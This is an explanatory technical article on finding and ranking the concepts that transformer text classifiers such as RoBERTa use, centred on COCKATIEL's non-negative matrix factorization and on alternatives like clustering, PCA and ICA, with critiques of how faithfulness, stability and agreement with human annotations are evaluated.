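# Finding and ranking the concepts a transformer text classifier uses, and checking them against human explanations

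## What a concept explanation of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative reviews. Many text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that turn each input into long lists of numbers before they output a label. A concept explanation describes this intermediate step in terms of recurring patterns in the numbers. An algorithm finds the patterns and ranks them by their influence on the prediction, and a person tries to work out what each one stands for. Researchers call the patterns concepts, though a pattern may or may not match an idea that people have a name for, such as bad acting. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to beer and film reviews. For the beer reviews, it also tested whether the patterns matched the passages that people had marked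 in the same texts.

Engineers still build small classifiers, largely because they are faster than large language models. A specialized model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large language model takes half a second to five seconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026).

### From language model to sentiment classifier

Transformer text classifiers are usually trained in two stages, which *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes for the Google model of that name. In pre-training, a program hides some words in a large body of unlabelled text and adjusts the model's weights step by step until the model predicts the hidden words well. In fine-tuning, engineers add a small output layer and train the whole model further on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019)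 kept BERT's architecture and improved the training with longer runs, bigger batches and over 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. Jourdan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify their reviews.

Such a model first splits a review into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a special marker in front. In the base size of BERT, each token becomes a list of 768 numbers, and the lists pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token's list with information from all the other tokens, so "warm" in "warm beer" ends up with different numbers from "warm" in "a warm performance". The marker's list draws on the whole text in the same way, but Devlin and colleagues note that it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model has been fine-tuned for a task.

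An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes for an input at a given layer. The classification head is the last small part of the model, which turns an activation into class scores. BERT's head is a single table of weights. If *C* is the marker's final activation, with *H* numbers in it, and there are *K* classes, the head multiplies *C* by a *K* × *H* table *W* and converts the results into probabilities:

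probabilities = softmax(*C* *W*ᵀ)

With two classes and 768 numbers, the head has 1,536 weights, on top of a model with 110 million. RoBERTa's head is a little deeper in Hugging Face's software library. A question on the company's forum, *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, reproduces the code. The marker's activation goes through an extra layer of the same width, then through tanh, a function that maps every number to between −1 and 1, and then through the layer that outputs the scores.

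A single number in an activation rarely stands for one recognizable concept, such as praise of the actors. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain that a neuron often responds to unrelated inputs because networks represent many concepts by spreading each one over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for patterns across all the numbers in the activation.

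### Highlighted words and concepts

Suppose a classifier labels this invented film review positive: "The plot is thin and half the jokes are old, but the two leads are so warm together that I left smiling."

A word-level attribution method gives each word a score for its contribution to that label. Occlusion methods remove a word and measure how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as the input changes slightly. The reader might see "warm" and "smiling" highlighted in favour of the label, and "thin" and "old" against it. This is useful, but the highlight on "warm" would look the same whether the model merely counted pleasant adjectives or had some pattern specific to praise of actors. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) made this criticism of attribution for image classifiers, arguing that it shows where the decisive parts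 of an input are but not what the model has picked up there.

A concept explanation compares this review with others. It might show that a pattern is strongly present in this review's activation and in those of "I could watch these two bicker for hours" and "you believe in the friendship", and that the pattern pushes the output towards positive. It might also show that a second pattern, shared with "you can guess the ending from the poster", is present more weakly. A person who reads these other reviews might name the patterns "chemistry between the leads" and "stale material".

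Two terms make this exact. A concept direction is a vector, as long as the activation itself, that stands for one concept. A concept coefficient is the number saying how strongly that concept is present in one piece of text. In CRAFT and COCKATIEL an activation *a* is roughly a weighted sum of *r* concept directions *w*, with the coefficients *u* as weights:

*a* ≈ *u*₁*w*₁ + *u*₂*w*₂ + … + *u*ᵣ*w*ᵣ

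Here *r* is small (10 or 20 in the beer experiments), so a few coefficients replace hundreds of numbers that people can't interpret, but any information the sum doesn't reproduce is lost.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether highlights help people see what a classifier relies on. They trained image classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, then tested the classifiers on pictures without captions to estimate how much each relied on the picture and how much on the caption. They showed 50 online workers heatmaps of pixel importance and asked which of the two had mattered more. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. This is a reason to distrust heatmaps, but it gives little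 evidence about whether concepts would have done better, because the workers saw no concept scores. The test also covered only two kinds of heatmap, on images.

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for text, which illustrates its software library and is not an experiment. A practitioner is debugging an emotion classifier that is often wrong, even though the highlighted words look plausible. Concepts computed for whole classes suggest that the model barely separates fear from sadness. The cause turns out to be that two data sources number the classes differently, which the highlighted words could not have shown.

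There is no agreed definition of a concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) list desirable properties instead of defining the term: each example of a concept should mean something on its own, the examples should resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts, and the concept should matter for predicting the class. Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned. Because this definition assumes what an evaluation should test, it is safer to call any recurring pattern that an algorithm finds in the activations a concept, and to treat its meaning and influence as open until someone has tested them.

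### When concepts enter, who chooses them, and what they cover

Some models have their concepts built in. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023) describes the concept bottleneck model, in which one part turns the input into concepts and another predicts the label from them. For text, EDUCE (2019) and ConRAT (2021) learn concepts while they learn the task. Because the prediction has to go through the concepts, we know the model uses them. But this approach requires training a new model, which is expensive for anyone who already has a good one. Jourdan and colleagues also regard EDUCE's low accuracy as a serious limitation.

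A post-hoc method explains a model that is already trained. It does not change the model's accuracy, but it needs evidence that its concepts reflect what the model does. COCKATIEL is a post-hoc method, although the model it explains is a slightly altered RoBERTa. It needs activations without negative numbers, which RoBERTa's standard head does not produce, so Jourdan and colleagues inserted a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, after the head's first layer. The activations therefore come from inside the head, after that first layer.

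People can also supply the concepts themselves, as in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method Kim and colleagues introduced. To find out whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary is the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activation slightly along that direction raises the zebra score. Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from one half.

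With supplied concepts, an analyst can test only what somebody has thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may pick the wrong ones. If a film review classifier relied on review length, an analyst with example sets for acting, plot and music would never find out. Nobody has to think of discovered concepts beforehand, but they come without names.

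Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation, such as a TCAV score, covers a whole class, while a local one, such as a set of highlighted words, covers a single text. A concept can matter a great deal to the positive class and still be absent from a given review. COCKATIEL provides both kinds of explanation by ranking the concepts for each class and marking the words in a single sentence that carry each concept.

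Automatic concept discovery developed first in work on images. ACE, introduced by Ghorbani and colleagues in 2019, cuts the pictures of a class into segments, clusters segments with similar activations, and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. For basketball pictures, the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected contained a jersey. Clustering puts each segment in only one group, so in 2022 Fel and colleagues built CRAFT on non-negative matrix factorization, which lets one image contain several concepts in different amounts. They also replaced the TCAV score, which depends on noisy gradients, with the total Sobol index, the share of the variance in the model's output that involves a given concept. COCKATIEL adapted this design to text in 2023, using sentences and whole reviews instead of image crops and RoBERTa instead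 of an image network.

### The steps of the work

Post-hoc discovery of concepts follows much the same course whatever algorithm the analyst prefers.

1. Collect activations. The analyst chooses an excerpt, the unit of text to analyse: a whole review, a sentence or a clause. (Jourdan and colleagues rule out one or two words as too unfocused.) The excerpts come from texts that the model itself assigns to the class, whatever the correct label is. Fel and colleagues give the reason: a selection of correctly classified examples would hide the model's biases and failures.
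2. Find concepts. An algorithm searches the table of activations for a small set of patterns that can approximately rebuild it.
3. Rank them. The analyst varies the concept coefficients, feeds the rebuilt activations to the rest of the model, and measures how much the class scores move.
4. Name them. Someone reads the excerpts and words in which a concept is strongest and writes a label. Jourdan and colleagues admit that the label will vary with the person looking.
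5. Check the result against people and against the model.

Poché and colleagues name concepts before ranking them. The computation allows either order, but one reason to rank first is that people can easily mistake a concept with an appealing name for an important one. CRAFT and COCKATIEL both estimate importance to guard against that bias.

### Agreement, faithfulness and simulatability

Suppose we find the concept "chemistry between the leads" in the film classifier. We might want to know three things about it, and each requires a separate test.

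Agreement with people is how closely an explanation matches what humans marked, wrote or judged sensible. It is commonly called plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an interpretation is to humans. One way to measure it is to compare concepts with passages that annotators marked, such as every mention of aroma in a set of beer reviews. Feldhus and Kopf caution that such datasets exclude concepts not obvious to a human observer.

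Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jourdan and colleagues take this to mean that whatever the explanation cites must play a causal role in the model's behaviour. They test this by removing concepts in order of rank and observing the output. All such tests measure faithfulness indirectly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so validation remains an open problem.

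Simulatability is how well someone shown the explanations can predict the model's outputs. In the protocol that Fel and colleagues use for images, people study a small set of inputs with the model's predictions and the explanations, then predict its outputs for new inputs. They try to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong.

An explanation can succeed on one of these and fail on the others. Agreement is the easiest to mistake for the others, because readers notice it first. But "chemistry between the leads" could match the annotators' marks perfectly while the classification head gives that information in the activation almost no weight. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with human marks does not consider how important a concept is to the model. The gap can be even wider when a separate program writes the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP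 Systems* gives the example of a text generator trained on human explanations, which can produce convincing reasons with no guarantee that the model used them. A convincing explanation also doesn't show that the prediction was right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as independent of both the model's correctness and the explanation's faithfulness.

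A faithful explanation may also look wrong to people. Most people asked why a picture shows basketball would mention the ball before the jerseys. If the network relies on the jerseys, an explanation that ranks them first is the useful one, because it exposes a shortcut that will fail when players wear other clothes. An evaluation that measured only agreement with people would give that explanation a low score.

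Faithfulness does not guarantee simulatability, because people must also be able to use the explanation, and twenty accurate coefficients per review may not help anyone. Nor do people's correct predictions of the model's outputs prove that an explanation is faithful. Most people can tell a positive review from a negative one unaided, so they will predict most of an accurate sentiment classifier's outputs even if the explanation is useless. The informative cases are the classifier's errors, where human-like concepts could even make people's predictions worse by steering them to the correct label when the model outputs the wrong one.

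*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. Jourdan and colleagues tested COCKATIEL for agreement on the beer reviews and for faithfulness on the film reviews. They left simulatability to later work.

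## Finding concepts by factorizing activations

COCKATIEL finds concepts by applying non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to a large table of activations. NMF approximates a table that has no negative numbers as the product of two smaller tables that also have none. If the analyst picks another layer, cuts the reviews up differently or asks for more concepts, NMF will produce different patterns to rank, name and compare with human marks.

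### The two tables

Suppose we want to know what a film-review classifier detects in the reviews it labels positive. We run it on a large collection of reviews, keep those it labels positive, and cut them into excerpts. We run each excerpt through the model on its own and record the activation at the last layer before the class scores. These activations form a table *A*, with one row for each of the *n* excerpts and one column for each of the *p* numbers in an activation.

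Jourdan and colleagues then look for the tables *U* and *W* that solve this problem:

minimize ½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with *U* ≥ 0 and *W* ≥ 0

The product *UW*ᵀ is a rebuilt version of *A*. To measure how good it is, subtract it from *A*, square every entry of the result and add up the squares. This total is the reconstruction error. (The ½ only makes the algebra tidier.)

*W* has *p* rows and *r* columns, where *r* is the number of concepts the analyst asks for. Each column of *W* is a concept direction. *U* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and each row holds the concept coefficients of one excerpt. With 10,000 excerpts, 768 numbers per activation and 20 concepts, *A* has 7.68 million entries, while *U* and *W* together have about 215,000.

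Neither table contains negative numbers, so concepts can only add to an activation. An excerpt is therefore a sum of parts, which is easier to interpret than a mixture of additions and subtractions. Jourdan and colleagues add that the constraint encourages zeros in both tables, so that a few concepts are often enough to describe an excerpt, but the constraint doesn't guarantee zeros.

A toy model with three numbers per activation shows how the tables fit together. Its two concept directions are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). We call them "acting" and "music" for readability, although the algorithm does not name them.

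| Invented excerpt | Coefficients (row of *U*) | Activation (row of *A*) |
|---|---|---|
| "The two leads are wonderful together." | (2, 0) | (4, 0, 2) |
| "The music gave me goosebumps." | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| "Lovely acting and a lovely score." | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |

The last excerpt contains both concepts equally, so its activation is 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 2). Both concepts contribute to the third number, so nobody could identify either one from that number alone. NMF takes only the right-hand column as input and finds the coefficients and directions together.

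Real activations rarely fit exactly. If the last excerpt had the activation (2, 1, 3), no non-negative mixture of the two directions would reproduce it. The closest mixture has coefficients of about 1.11 and 1.44 and gives (2.22, 1.44, 2.56), with a squared error of about 0.44. The classification head may depend on what is lost, which an analyst can check by feeding the rebuilt activations to the head and counting how many labels change.

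Fel and colleagues, who use the same objective in CRAFT, point out that finding the best pair of tables is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But if *W* is fixed, finding the best *U* is easy, because any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one. The same is true of finding *W* when *U* is fixed. Standard software therefore alternates between the two until the error stops falling. This leads to a local minimum, a pair of tables that small changes can't improve, though a quite different pair might be better.

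Once *W* exists, an analyst can also compute coefficients for new text by keeping *W* fixed and solving only for the new row of *U*. Fel and colleagues fit all the concepts at once. The formula that Jourdan and colleagues give for explaining single sentences fits each concept separately, which can make the coefficients too large when directions overlap. For the activation (2, 1, 2), it gives coefficients of 1.2 for acting and 1.5 for music instead of 1 and 1, because the whole of the third number is counted towards both concepts. If deleting "and a lovely score" changes the activation to (2, 0, 1), the acting coefficient falls from 1.2 to 1, so the deleted words appear to carry some acting. Fitting the concepts together gives an acting coefficient of 1 both before and after the deletion.

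### When a concept counts as present

The coefficients of different concepts have no common scale. If we doubled the acting direction to (4, 0, 2) and halved all the acting coefficients, the rebuilt table would be the same. An excerpt with a coefficient of 3 for acting and 2 for music therefore isn't necessarily more about acting.

Jourdan and colleagues count a concept as present in an excerpt if its coefficient there is among the highest 10% of that concept's coefficients. They report that this cut-off gave accurate explanations that were easy to interpret, but they publish no comparison with other cut-offs.

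The rule assigns every concept the same frequency, 10%. If 40% of the excerpts praise the acting, the rule will miss three quarters of them. If only 1% mention the costumes, at least nine in ten of the excerpts it counts for that concept will have little or nothing to do with costumes. With 20 concepts, the rule finds an average of two per excerpt, whatever the reviews are about. It is a reasonable way to collect strong examples for someone to read, but we shouldn't use it to estimate how common a concept is.

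### Whole reviews, sentences or clauses

An excerpt should be long enough to express an idea and short enough to contain only one. Jourdan and colleagues considered whole reviews, sentences and clauses, and presented results for the first two. Whole reviews are suited to capturing the mood of a text, while sentences give simpler concepts. The researchers required sentences to have at least six words and end in a full stop. The minimum length matters for the beer reviews, which contain many very short descriptions. They chose these settings by trial and error and acknowledged that others may work better elsewhere.

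Whole reviews make it harder to separate concepts that usually occur together. Suppose every positive review praised the acting and the music equally. Every activation in the toy model would then be a multiple of (2, 1, 2). A single direction would rebuild the table perfectly, so no factorization could separate acting from music. Sentences that mention only one of them provide evidence that the two are separate.

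Cutting up reviews creates a different problem, because the classifier was trained to judge whole reviews. For example, if a review says "I expected to hate it" and then praises the film, self-attention combines that sentence with the praise. On its own, the sentence may produce an activation closer to that of a complaint. The factorization would then describe how the model processes isolated sentences, which may differ from how it processes the same sentences in a review.

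CRAFT handles this problem better by cutting random crops from the images and resizing them to the network's usual input size. Fel and colleagues argue that this is safe because engineers now commonly train image networks on crops and mixtures of images, so the crops resemble the training data. The earlier method ACE filled the area around each image segment with a fixed value, which could introduce artefacts. Jourdan and colleagues describe no comparable training on single sentences. An analyst could include single sentences in fine-tuning, or run whole reviews with and without a sentence to see whether its effect resembles its activation in isolation.

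COCKATIEL takes excerpts from reviews that the model assigns to the class, without testing the individual sentences. A positive review might include the sentence "The plot is thin", which then goes into the positive table even if the model would label it negative on its own. This gives a fuller picture of the reviews the model labels positive, but it also means that a concept from the positive table is not necessarily a reason for that label.

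COCKATIEL makes a separate table for each class, so the third concept for positive reviews has no connection with the third concept for negative ones. If the model represents talk about the plot the same way in both classes, the analyst has to notice that the two concepts are alike. In her doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) later factorized the activations of all classes together when she studied how classifiers predict people's occupations from their biographies.

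### The layer

Jourdan and colleagues factorize the activation of the marker in front of the text, at the last layer before the class scores. This is still the usual practice. Poché and colleagues recommend using the marker's activation for classification and the activations of individual tokens for text generation.

The last layer has practical advantages. Only one more table of weights lies between the concepts and the class scores, which makes it simple to test what happens when a concept changes. The analyst also doesn't have to interpret the attention layers. Jourdan and colleagues stress this point because different attention weights can lead to the same output, which makes it risky to treat any one set of weights as an explanation. (NMF has a similar weakness, since different tables can rebuild the same activations.)

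The drawback is that distinctions between concepts may have disappeared by then. Fel and colleagues explain that a classifier has to make its classes easy to separate by the final layer. Activations from the same class tend to draw together along the way, and different concepts can merge. A beer classifier that predicts only whether the overall score is high doesn't need to distinguish praise of the colour from praise of the aroma, as long as both count towards a high score.

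If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT repeats the factorization at an earlier layer. The analyst takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept, computes their activations at the earlier layer and factorizes those activations into sub-concepts.

Fel and colleagues tested whether people found the sub-concepts more coherent than the original concepts. They showed volunteers five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 37 participants without expertise in computer vision were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also showed people a crop that belonged to both a concept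 and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group it fitted better. About three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any picture resembles a narrow group of similar pictures more than a broad one.

COCKATIEL has no such second pass. Choosing another layer wouldn't be enough to add one to RoBERTa, because the activations passed between its layers contain negative numbers, which this kind of NMF can't handle.

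### The number of concepts

The analyst has to choose *r* in advance. Jourdan and colleagues used 10 and 20 concepts for the beer reviews and 20 for the film reviews. Trying another number takes a few minutes on a graphics processor and leaves the classifier unchanged.

Reconstruction error alone can't determine the best *r*. The lowest possible error never increases as *r* rises, because an extra concept can always have coefficients of zero. If *r* equals the number of columns in *A*, the error can reach zero by making each number in the activation its own concept, but nobody could interpret those numbers in the first place. Too few concepts force unrelated patterns to share a direction, while too many can split one idea into several near-copies. Analysts can look for the point where extra concepts stop reducing the error by much, but they also have to read the excerpts.

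Increasing the number of concepts, *r*, can replace concepts already found. Suppose two excerpts have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). With one concept, the best direction is (1, 1), which rebuilds both excerpts as (1.5, 1.5). Two concepts can rebuild both excerpts exactly, but only if neither direction is (1, 1), so the best concept at *r* = 1 is lost at *r* = 2. If one direction were (1, 1), the other would lie on one side of it, and the excerpt on the other side couldn't be rebuilt exactly.

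Jourdan ran into this dependence in her work on occupations, where she used singular value decomposition (SVD), another way to split a table, and tried both 18 and 20 concepts on one of her models. In theory, SVD keeps its earlier directions when the analyst asks for more, while NMF does not, but she notes that her software produced different concepts for different values of *r*.

The choice of *r* also complicates the COCKATIEL paper's comparison of RoBERTa with an LSTM, an older and simpler kind of text network. Jourdan and colleagues found three dominant concepts per class in RoBERTa and only one in the LSTM, which roughly corresponded to positive or negative language. They took this to confirm that the LSTM represents the reviews in a more basic way. That may well be true, but their examples use 20 concepts for RoBERTa and 5 for the LSTM, so part of the difference could come from the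 settings. Using the same *r* for both models would be a fairer test.

### The added ReLU

Many image networks already have layers that end in a ReLU, so NMF can be applied directly to their activations. RoBERTa's standard head has no such layer, so Jourdan and colleagues had to add a ReLU.

With this change, the final layer can no longer distinguish −0.1 from −0.9, because both become zero. If training continues with the ReLU in place, the network can adapt by representing the difference in some other way. Jourdan and colleagues seem to have trained the beer classifier with the ReLU in place. They started from pre-trained RoBERTa and trained it for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). For the film classifier, they mention both a model already fine-tuned on film reviews and two epochs of fine-tuning, but don't make clear when they added the ReLU.

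COCKATIEL is therefore only partly post-hoc. It needs no retraining if the model already has a suitable non-negative layer. But someone who wants to explain past decisions by a standard RoBERTa classifier already in use can't apply this version of the method directly. They would have to change the head and retrain, and the explanation would then describe the new model, which might use different patterns even if it agreed with the old one on nearly every review.

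Jourdan and colleagues say that COCKATIEL explains a model without reducing its accuracy. Their beer classifier was 95.2% accurate, but they don't report the accuracy of the same model with its original head. Reporting both would show how changing the head affected accuracy. Comparing the two models' labels for individual reviews would also be useful, since models with equal accuracy can make different errors.

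Analysts can avoid retraining by forcing the activations to be non-negative. The COCKATIEL tool in Poché and colleagues' library has a setting for this called `force_relu`, according to the documentation published by for-sight-ai. But replacing negative activations with zero can change the output of a model that was trained with them. Suppose an activation is (0.8, −0.6) and the head computes the positive score by subtracting the second number from the first. The change lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.8. Analysts who use this shortcut should check that the predicted labels stay the same. Another option is Semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that accepts negative activations.

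### Why the answer may not be unique

Fel and colleagues note that the factorization is generally not unique, so NMF may have more than one correct answer even when the model, the excerpts, the layer and *r* are all fixed. This happens with the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example.

| | Directions | Coefficients of excerpt 1 | Coefficients of excerpt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
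| Factorization B | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both factorizations reconstruct the activations perfectly. In factorization A, each excerpt contains both concepts in different proportions, while in factorization B, each excerpt contains only one. Infinitely many solutions in between, such as the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3), also fit with zero error, so we can't choose among them by reconstruction error.

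The choice of factorization still affects the explanation. To measure how much the first excerpt depends on the first concept, we set that concept's coefficient to zero. This changes the activation from (2, 1) to (0, 1) in factorization A, and to (0, 0) in factorization B. The head may well respond differently to these two activations, and the concept may get a different rank. Both results are accurate for the same model, but they measure the effects of different changes to its activations.

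Some tables do have only one factorization. In the earlier example with acting and music, the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are the only exact solution with two concepts, apart from their order and scale, because each concept occurs alone in one excerpt and has a zero where the other has a positive number. Any other pair of non-negative directions would fail to rebuild at least one of those single-concept excerpts. This is another reason to use short excerpts, since a sentence is more likely than a whole review to contain a single concept. But nobody can tell by looking at thousands of real activations whether they include enough single-concept excerpts.

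On real tables, results also vary because the algorithm stops at a local minimum. Two runs from different starting points can end with different errors as well as different concepts. The run with the lower error is the better approximation, but when the errors are nearly equal, the analyst has two different descriptions that fit the data about equally well.

### Checking whether concepts are stable

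The basic check is to factorize the same table several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting point. The check requires seeds that produce different starting points. Fel and colleagues note that scikit-learn, a popular software package, starts NMF from an approximate singular value decomposition of the data. These runs all start from nearly the same place, so they can agree even if other solutions fit equally well.

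Concepts then have to be matched between the two runs, because their order is arbitrary and concept 4 in one run may be concept 11 in the other. An analyst can scale every direction to the same length, measure the similarity between directions from the two runs, and pair them so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Directions without negative numbers never have a cosine below 0, and they can look similar just because they share a few large entries. Comparing the matched pairs with pairs of different concepts from the same run therefore helps. If the matched pairs are hardly more alike, they are weak evidence that the two runs found the same concepts.

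Two factorizations can have similar concept directions but disagree about which excerpts contain a concept. In the two factorizations above, the direction (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with (2, 1), and excerpt 1 has the highest coefficient for the first concept in both. But excerpt 2 contains that concept only in factorization A. We therefore also need to compare the coefficients and the effects of removing each concept.

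Repeating the factorization with other reviews from the same source tests whether the concepts depend on the particular sample. Running it with slightly more or fewer concepts tests the choice of *r*, and fine-tuning the classifier again on the same task shows whether the patterns recur or are specific to one trained model. A concept that reappears with new seeds but not with new reviews may accurately describe the first sample but little else.

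These checks can also help when people can't make sense of a concept. Poché and colleagues observe that the problem may be the model, the set of concepts or the interpretation, and that we lack ways to tell which. If the concept disappears when the seed changes, the factorization is probably the cause, but if it recurs across seeds, the model may really use a pattern that people have no name for. Their library includes measures of reconstruction error and stability, so the checks no longer require much programming.

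For COCKATIEL on text, the published evidence includes neither the reconstruction error nor how often the concepts reappeared under different seeds. Jourdan and colleagues trained each model once. They used ten sets of 10,000 film reviews to repeat their test of the concepts' influence, but the spread they report is only for the test scores. We don't know whether another random start would have produced concepts that they would again have called "the favorite movie" and "middling movie".

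## Other ways to find concepts: clusters, linear directions and sparse autoencoders

An analyst who can't add a ReLU to the classifier, or who wants concepts for single words, needs an alternative to COCKATIEL's version of NMF. Poché and colleagues' library includes 15 methods, among them k-means clustering, PCA, ICA, Semi-NMF and several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Each takes a table of activations and returns concepts. Some allow only one concept per piece of text, while others allow several. The number of concepts can range from ten to many thousands.

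### Clusters of words

Clustering treats each group of similar activations as a concept, as ACE did with image segments. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) clusters the activations of words. It applies its method, ConceptX, to seven pre-trained transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, without fine-tuning them for any task.

The researchers ran 250,000 news sentences through each model and recorded each word's activation at every layer. They left out words that occurred fewer than ten times and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word, which gave about 25,000 different words. Because a word's activation depends on its sentence, the same word can appear in several clusters.

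The algorithm, hierarchical clustering, starts with every occurrence in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. The researchers stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer. Two standard ways of choosing the number had given unreliable results, so they looked for a balance between many small clusters and a few large ones.

Sajjad and colleagues described the clusters by comparing them with categories that people had already defined, including suffixes, capitalization, parts of speech and other grammatical categories, and categories of word meaning from WordNet and LIWC. A cluster matched a category if the two overlapped by at least 90%. The published formula divides the number of shared words by the size of the human category, so a cluster would match "noun" only if it contained at least 90% of all nouns, which is hardly possible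 with 1,000 clusters. The researchers probably divided by the size of the cluster instead, so that a cluster matches "noun" if at least 90% of its words are nouns.

The share of clusters that matched some category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R, with RoBERTa at 50.1%. XLM-R covers many languages and splits words into shorter pieces, so many of its clusters group words that share a string of letters. Its high score therefore doesn't mean it organizes language more like people do. XLNet had the lowest score even though it outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language tests.

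Many of the unmatched clusters combined categories. One contained countries and the related adjectives, and another contained several forms of verbs with similar meanings. Combinations of three categories could describe most of the unmatched clusters, but an analyst with enough combinations to choose from can describe almost any cluster. The percentage of clusters that match therefore depends on the list of categories as well as on the model.

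ConceptX also leaves open whether any cluster affects a prediction. A sentiment classifier may group past-tense verbs together and never use the grouping.

### From clusters to a single prediction

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, connected clusters to predictions. Their method, LACOAT, explains one classified text at a time:

1. Cluster the activations of words in the training texts. For classification, include the marker in front of each text as if it were a word. Yu and colleagues used 400 clusters for film reviews.
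2. Run a word-level attribution method on the new text and keep the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total attribution. The researchers used Integrated Gradients, but other attribution methods would also work.
3. Assign each of these tokens to a cluster, using a small classifier trained on the cluster memberships from step 1.
4. Show the reader what else is in the cluster. A large language model also writes a short summary of what the cluster has in common with the new text.

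At the last layer of the sentiment models, the token with the highest attribution is the marker. The explanation is then a group of similar texts from the training data, and the reader has to work out what they share.

The third step can pick the wrong cluster. At the last layer of a BERT sentiment model, it picked the correct cluster for 68% of held-out activations, and the correct cluster was among its top five choices for 94%.

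Yu and colleagues tested a cluster's influence by subtracting its average activation from the marker's activation. With RoBERTa on film reviews, this changed 44% of the predicted labels, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed 0.14%. This difference doesn't show that the specific concept mattered, because at RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the clusters came almost entirely from reviews of a single class. The average of a positive cluster, for example, includes whatever positive reviews have in common, so subtracting the average of any other positive cluster might change just as many labels. Subtracting the average of another cluster from the same class would have been a better control than subtracting a random vector.

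The researchers also asked four people to score explanations from LACOAT, COCKATIEL and Integrated Gradients for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 3. On the combined scores, LACOAT did at least as well as both of the others for 89% of the texts. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often people preferred LACOAT. The annotators' agreement with the combined ranking was also only fair. In a separate test with 50 texts, most annotators found the cluster helpful for 44 texts and the written summary helpful for 17.

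### PCA, SVD, ICA and Semi-NMF

A cluster either contains an activation or doesn't. PCA, SVD, ICA and Semi-NMF instead rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, as NMF does. All four accept negative activations, so they work on an unmodified RoBERTa classifier.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Reading these directions as concepts assumes that important patterns produce a lot of variation and that different patterns lie at right angles. Singular value decomposition (SVD) also uses directions at right angles but doesn't subtract the average. For any given number of directions, SVD rebuilds the original activations with the smallest squared error possible for a weighted sum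 of that many directions.

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows concept directions that aren't at right angles to each other. It assumes that the coefficients of different concepts don't follow a bell curve and are statistically independent, meaning that one coefficient doesn't help predict the others. Independence is doubtful for reviews, because people who praise the acting often praise the script too.

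Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the coefficients. So an excerpt can't contain a negative amount of a concept, but one concept can cancel part of another. K-means clustering is a special case of semi-NMF in which each excerpt has a coefficient of 1 for one concept and 0 for the rest.

The earlier example with activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) illustrates what signs change. Infinitely many pairs of NMF directions fit it perfectly. SVD gives one answer, apart from scale and sign:

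(2, 1) = 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1)

(1, 2) = 1.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1)

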